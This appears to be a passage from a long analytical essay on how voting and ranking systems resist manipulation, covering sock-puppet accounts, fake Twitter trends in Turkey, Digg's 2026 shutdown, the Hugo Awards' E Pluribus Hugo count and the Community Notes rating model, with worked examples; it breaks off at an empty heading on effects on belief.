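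The rule hurt the first camp more than its opponents, but most of what the camp lost was an advantage that came from having more hyperactive members. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a feed should count people or actions. There is a case for counting actions, since people who act often may care more, but on Facebook it also favors shared accounts and people with more free time.

The square root lowers the exponent on n from 1 to 0.5. One way to model Zuckerberg's 80% cut is to make that change 80% smaller, which lowers the exponent only to 0.9. The ratio between the two users would then be 63 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 originally and 10 to 1 under the full square root.

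Reducing the weight of every active user also discards useful information. Someone who has listened to thousands of obscure songs may be the best guide to which obscure songs are good. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, 2025) proposes giving very active users with unusual tastes more weight in training, so that a recommender relies less on what is already popular. These users pose a different problem from accounts that share political links all day, even if both take the same number of actions.

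### Splitting activity across accounts

Per-user weighting works per account, so a person who divides the same activity among several accounts can recover the influence the rule removed.

Suppose the user with 1,500 actions splits them equally among 100 accounts. Under the square-root rule, each account's 15 actions give it an influence of 3.87, for a total of 387. A single account would have 38.7, so splitting multiplies the user's influence by ten without any extra activity. In general, dividing actions equally among k accounts multiplies influence by √k, so even four accounts double it.

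Stronger rules make splitting more rewarding:

| Total influence of a user with n actions | 1,500 actions compared with 15 | Gain from splitting 1,500 actions over 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 to 1 | none |
| √n | 10 to 1 | 10 times |
| log(1 + n) | 2.6 to 1 | 38 times |
| the same for every active user | 1 to 1 | 100 times |

In every row, the ratio multiplied by the gain is 100, because the 100 small accounts each behave like an ordinary user and together have as much influence as 100 of them. Whatever the formula, the more it limits a single busy account, the more the account's owner gains by pretending to be many people.

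Splitting activity across accounts also makes it harder to find. 1,500 actions from one account stand out in any list of the most active users, but not when they are spread over 100 accounts with 15 actions each. The data scientists' hope that Sparing Sharing would protect Facebook against coordinated manipulation was therefore reasonable only if manipulators relied on a few very busy accounts or had difficulty opening and keeping new ones.

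Most hyperactive users would probably not go to this trouble. Someone who comments all day out of habit has no reason to manage 100 accounts and may not know that the weighting exists. Per-user weighting can limit their influence, but to counter deliberate manipulation, the platform also needs to detect which accounts belong together or make extra accounts hard to create.

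## Fake crowds: Twitter trends in Turkey and Digg's 2026 relaunch

Limiting each account's influence does little against people who control many accounts. In Turkey, sellers used fake and hijacked accounts to put advertisements and political slogans among Twitter's most visible topics. In 2026, a new version of Digg closed two months after opening to the public, and its chief executive said fake accounts had made its votes impossible to trust.

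### Why trending lists favour bursts

Twitter's "trends" were words and hashtags that many people had suddenly started using. Clicking on one brought up the posts that contained it. In 2019 the top five trends appeared on the site's main page, and Twitter updated the list every five minutes.

A list of the most-used words would hardly change from one day to the next, so a trending list has to measure growth. Twitter kept its formula secret, but a simple version could compare a word's recent use with its usual use:

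burst score = (posts in the last five minutes + 10) / (usual posts in five minutes + 10)

Adding ten to both numbers stops very rare words from getting extreme scores. If a common word usually appears in 1,900 posts every five minutes and now appears in 2,000, it scores 1.05. A new slogan that appears in 400 posts in five minutes scores 41. If the same 400 posts were spread over a whole day, the slogan would average 1.4 posts every five minutes and score only about 1.1. A few hundred accounts that all post at once can therefore outrank thousands of ordinary users.

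### Nineteen thousand fake trends

*The Power of Deletions* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019, later updated) documented a trade in fake Twitter trends that began in Turkey around June 2015. Sellers made many accounts post a customer's chosen phrase at about the same time, then deleted the posts, usually within ten minutes.

To find these attacks, the researchers combined a list of everything that had trended in Turkey since 2013 with the Internet Archive's 1% sample of all tweets, which records deletions. The fake posts were easy to recognise because they consisted of random Turkish dictionary words. After labelling 4,255 trends by hand, the researchers decided to class a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted posts of this kind (roughly 400 on the whole site) and more than 45% of all such posts about the trend had been deleted. When they tested this rule on 851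 later trends, it raised no false alarms and missed about 1% of the fakes.

The rule identified 108,682 accounts that had pushed 19,485 different phrases by September 2019. In summer 2019, attacked phrases made up an average of 47.5% of the trends that reached Turkey's top five each day, and 19.7% of those that reached the worldwide top ten. These are minimum figures because a 1% sample misses some attacks. Attacked phrases made up only 6.6% of all trends in Turkey's top 50 since 2015, which suggests that sellers aimed for the positions people would see.

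Elmas and colleagues concluded that the attacks created at least 90.6% of the attacked trends from scratch, rather than boosting phrases that were already popular. Attacked phrases typically reached the list about five minutes after the posts appeared, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. They stayed on it for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten.

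A place on the list did not guarantee an audience. In the researchers' data, one café's advertisement trended but drew no posts from anyone except the attackers. But "Syrians get out", which attackers pushed onto the list in September 2018, started a real argument among users and politicians. News outlets and academic papers then discussed the slogan, according to *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered* (2021) from EPFL, the Swiss university where the researchers worked.

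The buyers had little in common. Of the 6,566 attacked phrases that trended in 2019, about a third were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites. Others asked the government for jobs or pardons, and 802 were political. Slogans supporting the ruling party outnumbered those supporting the main opposition party by 381 to 118, but one group of accounts promoted 80 of each, which suggests that a business was selling to both sides. Prices started at 170 lira, or about $20.

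Many of the accounts belonged to real people. In a sample of 1,031 that were still active, 486 had posted original messages and held conversations like ordinary users. Some supported the opposition in their visible posts, yet 43 of the accounts had also posted, and then deleted, the hashtag "We love Erdoğan". The researchers interviewed 13 owners and confirmed that attackers were using their accounts. Some owners had not known, while others knew but felt helpless or did not think it mattered because the posts disappeared quickly.

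### Counting deleted posts

The attack worked because Twitter's software ignored deletions when it chose trends. In 70.6% of the 1,650 attacks the researchers followed in detail, the attackers had deleted every fake post in the sample before the phrase reached the trends list. A user who clicked on the trend would have seen none of the posts that put it there. Deletion also hid the evidence from the owners of hijacked accounts.

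Elmas and colleagues suggested taking deletions into account, for example by heavily penalising a trend for each deleted post. But opponents could then suppress a genuine trend by posting its hashtag and deleting their posts. Subtracting deleted posts from the count would avoid this. Attackers could still leave their posts up, but then readers and account owners could see them.

The researchers told Twitter about the attacks in July 2019. Twitter acknowledged the problem but declined to change anything, saying it concerned spam detection and was not a software vulnerability. In June 2020 Twitter removed 7,340 accounts that it linked to the ruling party's youth wing. The researchers found only 77 of these accounts in the attacks they studied, and the attacks continued. They contacted Twitter again that July and got a positive first response, but according to EPFL the company then stopped answering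 their emails. The flaw was still there in 2021.

### Digg's second closure

Digg had already struggled with a voting bloc in 2009 and 2010. In 2025 its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. They planned to combine several signs that an account was genuine, and considered asking people to prove they owned a product before joining a community about it. The new site opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed in March.

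In a letter quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said that spammers arrived almost immediately because Google still gave weight to links from Digg. A spammer could therefore profit from a link there even if no Digg user clicked on it. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside services to find more, but Mezzell said this wasn't enough. He wrote that when a site's votes and comments can't be trusted, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on".

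Mezzell also gave a commercial explanation. Digg had presented itself as an alternative to established sites, which he called "a race we were never going to win". Companies have a reason to blame bots rather than admit that too few people wanted their product, so he is more credible for offering both explanations. We can't tell from the number of bans which mattered more without knowing how many genuine users Digg had.

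The two problems probably made each other worse. A site with few voters is easier to manipulate, and a front page full of spam gives newcomers little reason to stay.

Digg returned in May as a site that collects news about artificial intelligence. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reported that the site followed 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, whom it chose using the network of connections on X. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was at the top of the list. Tech Edition's *Digg returns with a new focus on AI news aggregation* noted that Rose did not explain in his announcement how Digg would prevent another bot problem. A fixed list is a partial defence, because a spammer cannot join it just by opening an account, but it also deliberately lets a small group decide what is news.

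### From fake reactions to real readers

Fake accounts matter most when they change what other people see. Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated this in *CoSimRec*, using small recommender systems built from public records of news reading, film ratings and music listening. Each simulation had 200 users and 1,000 items, and a group of coordinated accounts tried to promote 40 of the items. In each of 30 rounds, the coordinated accounts reacted to those 40 items, the recommender gave every other user a list of ten items, and those users' simulated reactions influenced the next round.

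The researchers mainly measured the share of places in ordinary users' lists that went to the 40 targets. They ran each simulation with and without the coordinated activity and took the difference. The table gives the increase in percentage points when the accounts concentrated on shared targets within short periods.

| Ranking rule | News | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
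| Popularity | 2.6 | 14.1 | 47.0 |
| Popularity combined with personal taste, freshness and quality | 8.4 | 15.6 | 39.4 |

In the music simulation with popularity ranking, the targets gained nearly five of the ten places in an average user's list. They gained nothing under random ranking because it ignored all reactions. Personalisation was not a reliable defence. For news and films, the targets gained more under the combined rule than under simple popularity ranking.

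A more complex recommender, which learns from the network of connections between users and films, showed almost no effect from fake profiles until they reached a ratio of 20%. At 25%, the targets gained about 3.5 points. Fake profiles that rated only the target film had almost no effect at any level. In the music simulations, the same amount of coordinated activity achieved less as the number of users rose from 200 to 1,000.

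These results support the idea that fake reactions can affect what real readers see through a ranking rule, but the percentages do not apply to actual platforms because the simulated users followed assumed patterns of behaviour and the systems were tiny. Li and colleagues also found that concentrated activity had more effect than more scattered activity, but the concentrated activity involved about twice as many reactions, so timing may not explain the difference.

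### Inflated views before the 2026 midterms

Fake crowds can also inflate a post's view count. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a Russian-linked network called Matryoshka posted videos on X in which well-known actors appeared to call Democrats criminals. In October, Bloomberg found that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of such videos, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

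A high view count may attract real viewers through herding, much as false download counts made some songs popular in the Music Lab follow-up. Bot views also undermine the proposal to show how many people viewed a post beside how many shared it, since a bot's view looks the same as that of someone who reads without sharing.

If a feed ranked posts by votes per view, attackers could also lower a rival post's rate by viewing it without voting. A post with 40 upvotes from 500 readers has a rate of 8%, and adding 1,500 fake views would cut that to 2%.

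But fake activity does not always attract an audience. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes another Russian operation on X that October, in which more than 1,000 accounts reposted material about 150,000 times over three days. Within days, X had removed most of the reposts by suspending accounts, and the original posts had attracted little genuine engagement. Each account had reposted only about once every 14 minutes, but together they produced about 80 reposts a minute. A limit on hyperactive users might have missed these accounts, because only their combined activity was unusual.

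### Detecting fake accounts

Software can look for accounts that act together. In the CoSimRec simulations, lowering the rank of items that received synchronised reactions reduced the targeted items' exposure under every combination of data and ranking rule tested. Making the lists more varied increased that exposure on average. But the software had perfect information about which reactions were synchronised, and a real site would have to estimate this.

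Even with a good detector, a site that discards votes from every flagged account can silence more real users than fake ones. Suppose a site has 100,000 accounts, of which 2,000 are fake. A detector that finds 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will catch 1,800 fake accounts and 1,960 real ones. Fans, protesters and people responding to an emergency also act together, so Li and colleagues recommend using signs of coordination to slow or review activity before suppressing it.

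Detection may also require the site to record when, where and on what device people act, which reduces their privacy. Banning hijacked accounts would punish their owners, so Elmas and colleagues suggested forcing these users to change their passwords instead. That may not be enough. In their own test, the researchers deliberately let attackers gain access to a new account and then changed its password, but the attackers kept using it until the researchers logged out of every open session.

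Platforms still miss many fake accounts. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research centre, tested seven platforms by buying fake engagement and received over 100,000 interactions from more than 30,000 accounts. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the centre identified, the highest rate in any of its tests so far, but buying engagement remained cheap and easy.

### Making accounts cost more

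A site can charge for an account, or require something that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a phone number or months of ordinary participation. What matters to an attacker is how often they can reuse each account. If an attack needs k accounts that cost c each, and each account survives for m attacks, then

cost per attack = kc / m

The account that Elmas and colleagues let attackers use took part in 580 attacks in about four months. If a fake trend needs 400 accounts at $5 each, and every account lasts for 580 attacks, the accounts cost only $3.45 per attack. If the site catches them after ten attacks, the cost rises to $200 per attack, ten times the lowest price the Turkish sellers charged. A fee therefore works much better when combined with detection, but it doesn't stop attackers from hijacking accounts whose owners have already paid.

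Charging a fee to vote can exclude many people. For some, $5 is a day's food. Many others could afford it but would rather not vote than pay, and losing them would give the remaining fake accounts more influence. Digg's idea of asking for proof of ownership could similarly have excluded people who wanted advice before buying.

### One account per person

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a human who has no other account on the site. A company might check passports or scan people's irises, or existing members might vouch for newcomers they have met. If this worked perfectly, people couldn't get around per-user weighting by splitting their activity among several accounts.

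Checking identity documents could let a company link every vote to a name, which is dangerous for people who criticise their government. To reduce this risk, the organisation that checks identities can issue a cryptographic credential that proves to a site that the holder is a unique person without revealing who they are. But users still have to trust whoever performs the check. If the check uses iris scans, a stolen database would cause more lasting problems than stolen passwords, because people can't change their eyes.

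Any such check also excludes people who lack the right documents or equipment, or who refuse to take part. It confirms who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Almost half of the sampled accounts in Turkey appeared to belong to real people, who could have passed an identity check before attackers took over their accounts. Others might rent theirs out.

### Counting votes through a trust network

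Fake accounts are easy to create, but persuading real people to befriend them is harder. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that uses this difference. SumUp starts with a map of which users trust each other and picks one trusted user to collect votes. A vote counts only if it can reach the collector along links between users, and each link can carry a limited number of votes.

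Most links can carry only one vote, but those near the collector can carry more because votes from many parts of the network pass through them. Suppose an attacker creates 1,000 fake accounts and links them to one another, but persuades only five real users to trust any of them. All 1,000 votes must pass through those five links, so only about five will count. If users report that votes arriving through a link are fake, SumUp can reduce the link's capacity further. The researchers applied the method to voting records from the original Digg and found strong evidence of attacks on many articles that had become popular.

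The same limit can discard honest votes. If 40 people in a small language community have only three links to the rest of the site, about three of their votes will count. Someone with no links gets no vote, which is a serious problem for newcomers and people who only read the site. The site also has to know who trusts whom, and some users may not want to reveal that.

SumUp also depends on links reflecting real trust. A hijacked account keeps its owner's friends, so its votes can still be counted. A bloc of real people can also form links just to trade votes, as the Digg Patriots did with their mutuals, and keep most of its influence.

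## The Hugo Awards: a voting rule that limits blocs

The Hugo Awards are annual prizes for science fiction and fantasy. Their nomination round resembles the front page of a feed, because hundreds of works compete for a few top places and votes are spread thinly among them. In 2015, works on two published lists took most of those places, although only a minority of voters followed the lists. The awards then adopted a counting rule designed to limit voting blocs, which its designers could test on real ballots.

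### How a minority swept the nominations

Members of the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon), who pay to join, vote on the Hugo Awards in two rounds. Until 2016, each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became the finalists. Members then ranked the finalists to choose a winner.

*A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) traces the trouble to 2013, when the novelist Larry Correia urged blog readers to register as voters. His followers, who became known as the Sad Puppies, had a "slate", or list of works to nominate, in 2014. In 2015 Brad Torgersen published a new Sad Puppies slate, and Theodore Beale, an author and editor known as Vox Day, published an overlapping one for a group called the Rabid Puppies.

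Slate works took all five places in seven of the 17 categories. In six others, every eligible slate work got a place, and other works got in only because the slates listed fewer than five. In the remaining four, slate works took 15 of the 20 places.

In Best Novelette, a fairly typical category, about 300 of the 1,044 voters (29%) nominated more slate works than other works. The rest spread their nominations so widely that only 24% of them named any of the five most popular works outside the slates. In Quinn and Schneier's example, 800 voters each nominate three of 20 similar works. An average work gets 120 nominations, so 200 people who all name the same five works can take every place. A slate also makes voting easier, since people can support it without reading anything on it.

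The majority could respond in the final round, where members can rank "No Award" alongside the finalists. This option means that none of the finalists deserves the prize (LAcon V, 2026). In 2015 No Award won five categories, as many as in all the awards' earlier history. The only slate nominee to win was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which had enough other support to become a finalist without the slate.

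Slate voters could therefore determine the nominees but not the winners. However, when they had filled every place in a category, the majority could only withhold the prize, because the works it might have preferred were not on the ballot.

### E Pluribus Hugo

Jameson Quinn, a statistician, and Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, worked out a new rule with science fiction fans on the blog Making Light. They called it E Pluribus Hugo, "out of many, a Hugo". Members still nominate up to five works without ranking them. The Hugo Awards' *Understanding the Nominations Tallying* sets out how the count works:

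1. Each ballot has one point, which it divides equally among its nominees that are still in the running.
2. Officials add up the points for each work and find the two works with the fewest.
3. Of those two, they eliminate the one that appears on fewer ballots.
4. They recalculate the points and repeat the process until only the finalists remain.

When a work drops out, its supporters' points move to their other nominees. Someone who named five works gives each a fifth of a point at first, but gives a full point to the last one left.

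Suppose there are five places and a bloc of about 150 people. The bloc's five works have 146, 147, 148, 149 and 150 nominations, because a few members left one out. Five rival works have 140, 130, 120, 110 and 100 supporters, none of whom nominated anything else. A plain count gives the bloc all five places. Under the new rule, the count goes like this:

| Round | Bloc works left | Points for each | Lowest rival's points | Eliminated |
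|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 30 | 100 | bloc work with 146 nominations |
| 2 | 4 | about 38 | 100 | bloc work with 147 |
| 3 | 3 | about 50 | 100 | bloc work with 148 |
| 4 | 2 | about 75 | 100 | bloc work with 149 |
| 5 | 1 | 150 | 100 | rival with 100 |

In each of the first four rounds, the two works with the fewest points both belong to the bloc, so one of the bloc's works is eliminated. The last one left has all the bloc's points, which is enough to avoid elimination. The bloc ends up with one of the five places, in line with its 20% share of the 750 voters.

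Points alone would have been enough to limit the bloc here. But if points also decided which work to eliminate, naming a second work could take half a point from a voter's favourite when it was close to elimination. Many people might then nominate only one work, which would scatter the majority's votes even further. Using the number of ballots for the final decision reduces this risk, because naming a second work doesn't lower the first work's count.

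A bloc can still gain something by planning, but Quinn and Schneier argue that if its members share no preferences with other voters, the best strategy wins at most one more place than nominating the whole slate. Suppose the bloc in the example had 170 members. Nominating all five works would win one place. If every member instead nominated work X, and between 111 and 119 of them also nominated work Y, both would become finalists. With fewer than 110 nominations, Y would lose to a rival, and with more than 120, it would take so many points from X that the two would compete with each other. To choose the right number, the bloc would need to know its rivals' totals almost exactly.

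### Tests on past ballots

Quinn and Schneier added simulated bloc voters to the real ballots cast in six categories in 2014, the year before the sweep. Each bloc voter named the same five works, which nobody else named. The table shows what share of all voters the bloc needed to reliably win most of the five places.

| Places won | Plain count | E Pluribus Hugo | Variant with smaller fractions |
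|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% | 35% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 49% |
| 5 | 19% | 54% | 66% |

Under the new rule, a bloc needed a majority of voters to win all five places, compared with less than a fifth under the old one. But 26% was still enough to win three of the five, because the rule divides places in proportion only among voters who still have a work in the running. Many ordinary voters had named only works that were eliminated early.

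The same problem limited the rule's effect on the real 2015 ballots. Across 16 categories, the rule would have removed ten slate works and left at least one non-slate finalist in every category. In Best Novelette, though, the slates would still have taken four places. About 300 people leaned towards the slates, while only about 180 others had named a leading alternative, so the slates had roughly 60% of the votes that still mattered near the end.

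4brad's *Fears confirmed on failure of fix to Hugo awards* called it a failure almost as bad as a sweep if three or four of the five finalists came from a slate. That criticism is fair if the aim was to keep slates out, but even one outside finalist helps if the aim was to give the majority something to vote for, although it leaves them little choice.

The variant in the table would have been stricter. Under it, a ballot with two works left would give each a third of a point instead of a half, and one with three left would give each a fifth instead of a third. It would have removed seven more slate works if applied to the 2015 ballots.

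Nicholas Whyte, who administered the 2017 awards, calculated how many voters a slate would have needed in Best Novella in 2015 in *The 2017 WSFS Business Meeting* (2017), on his blog From the Heart of Europe. Under the old count, 125 disciplined voters could have taken all five places. Under E Pluribus Hugo, a slate would have needed 84 voters for one place, 191 for two, 310 for three and 621 for all five. The variant would have kept the requirement for one place at 84 but raised it to 286 for two. Both rules let a small group win a place but require many more voters for each additional one.

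A rule that removes bloc favourites might also remove works that many people like. Whyte checked this in *Third of three posts* (From the Heart of Europe, 2016) by applying the new rules to earlier awards, including the increase from five finalists to six. Twenty-two of the actual finalists from 2015 and 2016 would have lost their places, and final voters had ranked all of them below No Award. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because some voters ranked slate works low in protest. In 2014, before the slates had much success, only two finalists would have lost their places, and they had placed fifth and last in their categories.

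### Results since 2017

Members approved the rule 186 to 62 in 2015, but it needed a second vote in 2016, so that year's awards still used the old count. File 770, a science fiction news site, found that 64 of Vox Day's 81 recommendations initially reached the 2016 ballot. No Award won another two categories.

The new count took effect in 2017, and the number of finalists in each category rose to six, although members could still nominate only five works. Vox Day responded by recommending only one or two works in most categories. File 770 (2017) reported that 16 of his 22 recommendations got enough support to become finalists, but five of those were ineligible, which left 11 among the 108 finalists. Final voters ranked eight of the 11 below No Award, according to The Hugo Awards' *2017 Hugo Awards* (2017), and every category had a winner.

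It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the rule. File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022) reports that Vox Day attributed the shorter slate to the new count, but the slate had also lost most of its supporters. Whyte had estimated that there were several hundred slate voters in 2015 and 2016, and File 770 estimated that only 80 to 90 remained. In Best Short Story, the slate's pick had 87 nominations and at least six other works had more, so even a full slate of five with that much support would have won no places under a plain count. The rule may have contributed to the loss of supporters too, since people have less reason to buy a membership when their votes can win only one place.

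The 2017 results also showed a drawback of the rule. Sanford (2017), in *Measuring the slow Hugo Award death of the rabid puppies*, noticed that the slate's short story had 87 nominations and exactly 87 points, so none of its supporters' other choices, if they made any, had survived. Most finalists had far fewer points than nominations because their supporters had also nominated other finalists. Whyte put the average at 64.6 points for every 100 nominations.

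This helped the slate overtake more popular works. Worldcon 75's *2017 Hugo report #2* (2017) shows that "Things With Beards" missed the short story ballot with 88 nominations, while the slate's pick made it with 87. In the novel editor category, Vox Day became a finalist with 83 nominations, while Patrick Nielsen Hayden, with 118, did not. A plain count with six places would have reversed both results.

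Quinn and Schneier had expected that nominating a single work would rarely succeed. A work in sixth place by nominations would have to climb to fourth by points, which they thought unlikely if its supporters had much the same tastes as everyone else. The slate's supporters had different tastes, and its picks in these two categories were seventh and eighth by nominations but third by points.

Whyte thinks this is a good feature because it lets fans of something obscure win a place without joining a slate, and final voters can still reject their choice. But it also lets a choice backed by 83 people who agree with other voters on nothing else outrank one backed by 118 people whose tastes are more widely shared.

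Complexity is the other main objection. The 2017 short story count took 224 rounds. A former administrator commented on File 770 that nobody could repeat such a count by hand, and gave this as one reason for retiring from the job. Supporters replied that anyone can inspect the software, and that voters already had to trust officials to check eligibility and combine different spellings of a title. The old system was still easier to understand, because the five works with the most nominations made the ballot, whereas a work can now lose to one with fewer nominations.

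### Proportional ranking in feeds

Proportional ranking gives each group of voters a share of the top places in line with its size, which Reddit's per-community penalty does not. In the earlier Digg example, 600 liberals and 400 conservatives each vote for every story from their own side, and the liberals take all ten places. If each voter had one point to divide among the stories they vote for, as under E Pluribus Hugo, the liberals would get six places and the conservatives would get four without needing to organise.

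*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, by Revel, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025), applies a looser rule to choosing which comments to highlight. Suppose a platform has n users and room for k comments. In any group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment, at least one member must approve of one of the chosen comments. This rule, called "justified representation", comes from work by Aziz and colleagues (2017) on electing committees.

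It guarantees much less than a proportional share. In the Digg example, one conservative story would satisfy it, because all 400 conservatives like that story. But this weaker guarantee lets the platform fill the remaining places using any other measure, such as likes or civility.

Revel and colleagues tested the idea on comments about American campus protests from two sessions on Remesh, a service that lets people answer questions and vote on one another's answers. Each session had about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, software chose eight comments, so a group needed about 38 people to have a claim to a place. The software added comments one at a time until every such group was represented, then filled the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

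| Measure used to score comments | People with no comment they approved of, before | After | Average loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | about 5% |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | about 6% |
| Software's rating of how constructive the text was | 4% | 2% | about 15% |

The second measure is a simple form of bridging-based ranking. It can leave out comments that only one camp likes, whereas justified representation can require the platform to include one.

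The loss was small because the software never needed more than two of the eight places to represent every group. Suppose there are k places and users fall into g groups, each with a comment that all its members like. Reserving one place for each group leaves k − g places for the highest-scoring comments, so the total score falls by at most a fraction g/k. With eight places and two groups, the loss can't exceed a quarter. The loss can be much larger when users don't form a few clear groups.

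These results are promising, but the test was limited. Each participant had voted on only a few comments, so the researchers used software to guess participants' opinions on the rest. The researchers also re-ranked old comments and did not observe how people would react to the new selection.

### Who counts as a voter

Worldcon can list its voters because they have bought memberships. A feed has no such list, and Revel and colleagues leave open whether n should include everyone on the platform or only those who saw a post. If all users count, a group on a site of 100,000 would need 10,000 members to have a claim to one of ten places. If only the 2,000 people who opened a discussion count, it would need 200, and a bloc could gather that many by sending its members there.

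Fake accounts are a greater danger. Giving every ballot one point is the strictest kind of per-user weighting, so it rewards extra accounts the most. If each of the 150 bloc members in the worked example controlled four accounts, the bloc would win four of the five places instead of one. A Worldcon bloc would have to pay for every additional membership.

Justified representation identifies groups from the votes, so a platform doesn't have to label anyone's politics. But the platform still sets the minimum group size when it chooses the number of places. A group needs 12.5% of users if there are eight places, and only 3.3% if there are 30. The platform must also decide what counts as approval. If it uses likes, people who read without reacting belong to no group and have no claim to a place.

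The rule also entitles a large enough group to representation no matter what it supports, including spam or abuse. Hugo voters could rank such a finalist below No Award, but a feed shows the selected posts to readers immediately, so the platform would have to remove unacceptable posts before applying the rule.

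## Community Notes: ranking by agreement between opposing camps

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on X, requires agreement between groups that usually disagree, whereas proportional rules such as the Hugo Awards' give each group of voters its own share of the places. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note under the post only if raters with opposing views find it helpful. A bloc of like-minded raters therefore gains little by adding more votes.

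### From Birdwatch to other platforms

Twitter began testing the system in the United States in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the team that built it recalled showing prototypes to hundreds of people across the political spectrum, who liked notes that addressed the specific post and cited sources.

At first, Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that outside researchers considered vulnerable to coordinated abuse. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard et al., 2022) describes the model that replaced this rule. Twitter made notes visible to all its American users in October 2022 and renamed the system Community Notes the following month.

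To join Community Notes, people need a verified phone number, at least six months on X and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025). New members can only rate notes. They earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual status.

Other companies have copied the idea. YouTube began a pilot in June 2024, Meta announced its version in January 2025, and TikTok launched its own, Footnotes, in April 2025 (Vu and Saling, 2026, *Trust the crowd*). Meta's version replaced its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) reports that X and Meta use the same basic type of model.

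In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It is not yet showing the notes to the public there and is keeping its professional fact-checkers during the test (Loupia, 2026, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*). But Meta was suggesting that the fact-checkers' work could end (Bell, 2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). Losing it might weaken the notes too, because volunteers rely on professionals' research. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that one in twenty notes on X refers to a fact-checking source, with a higher share on sensitive topics.

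### How the model separates helpfulness from viewpoint

The software records a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then looks for numbers that predict these ratings as closely as possible:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is an overall average, iᵤ is the leniency of rater u, and iₙ is the helpfulness of note n. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, and both can be positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

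The software infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without being told their politics. Suppose Ana and Ben rate notes 1 and 2 helpful and notes 3 and 4 unhelpful, while Carl and Dee do the reverse. Every note has two helpful ratings out of four, so differences in helpfulness can't explain the pattern. Differences in viewpoint can. Count helpful as 1 and unhelpful as 0, and assign viewpoints of +1 to Ana and Ben, −1 to Carl and Dee, +0.5 to notes 1 and 2, and −0.5 to notes 3 and 4. Adding the product of the rater's and note's viewpoints to the average rating of 0.5 then predicts all 16 ratings exactly. Reversing every sign gives the same predictions, so the software can identify who disagrees with whom but not which side is the left.

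This is a form of collaborative filtering. Community Notes uses the viewpoint term to account for partisan support, then scores the note by what remains, iₙ. An ordinary recommender would instead use the viewpoint term to show each person the notes they are likely to approve of.

When all of a note's support comes from one camp, however, either its helpfulness or its viewpoint could explain the ratings. The model settles this by adding a penalty for large numbers to the total error that it tries to minimise:

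Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The penalties apply to every rater and note. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the software attributes one-sided support mostly to viewpoint. In the 2022 version, X displayed a note if iₙ was at least 0.40 and labelled it "not helpful" if iₙ was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

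Suppose the raters in one camp have a viewpoint of +1, those in the other have −1, all have a leniency of zero, and the overall average is 0.5. A helpful rating is then 0.5 above average. If 100 people from the first camp call a note helpful and nobody else rates it, the software divides this 0.5 between iₙ and fₙ. The total penalty is lowest when fₙ is five times iₙ, so the note's helpfulness, iₙ, is only a sixth of 0.5, or about 0.08.

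If five people from each camp call a note helpful, a nonzero fₙ would improve the prediction for one camp and worsen it for the other. The best value of fₙ is therefore zero, and iₙ has to account for almost all of the 0.5.

| First camp's ratings | Second camp's ratings | Helpfulness (iₙ) | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 helpful | 5 helpful | 0.49 | Yes |
| 100 helpful | None | 0.08 | No |
| 1,000 helpful | None | 0.08 | No |
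| 100 helpful | 5 helpful | 0.50 | Yes |
| 100 helpful | 5 unhelpful | 0.00 | No |

The second note stays unpublished after another 900 ratings from the same camp, but five from the other camp are enough to publish it. The old 84% rule would have approved all five notes, including the last, which 95% of its raters called helpful.

The example treats the raters' viewpoints as already known, but the real software estimates everyone's numbers together. The 2022 version also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who had agreed with the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time and people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters.

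X has since added further models and checks. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that one of them blocks notes whose viewpoint is 0.5 or more from the centre. Every model still places raters and notes on a single line.

### Effects on belief and sharing

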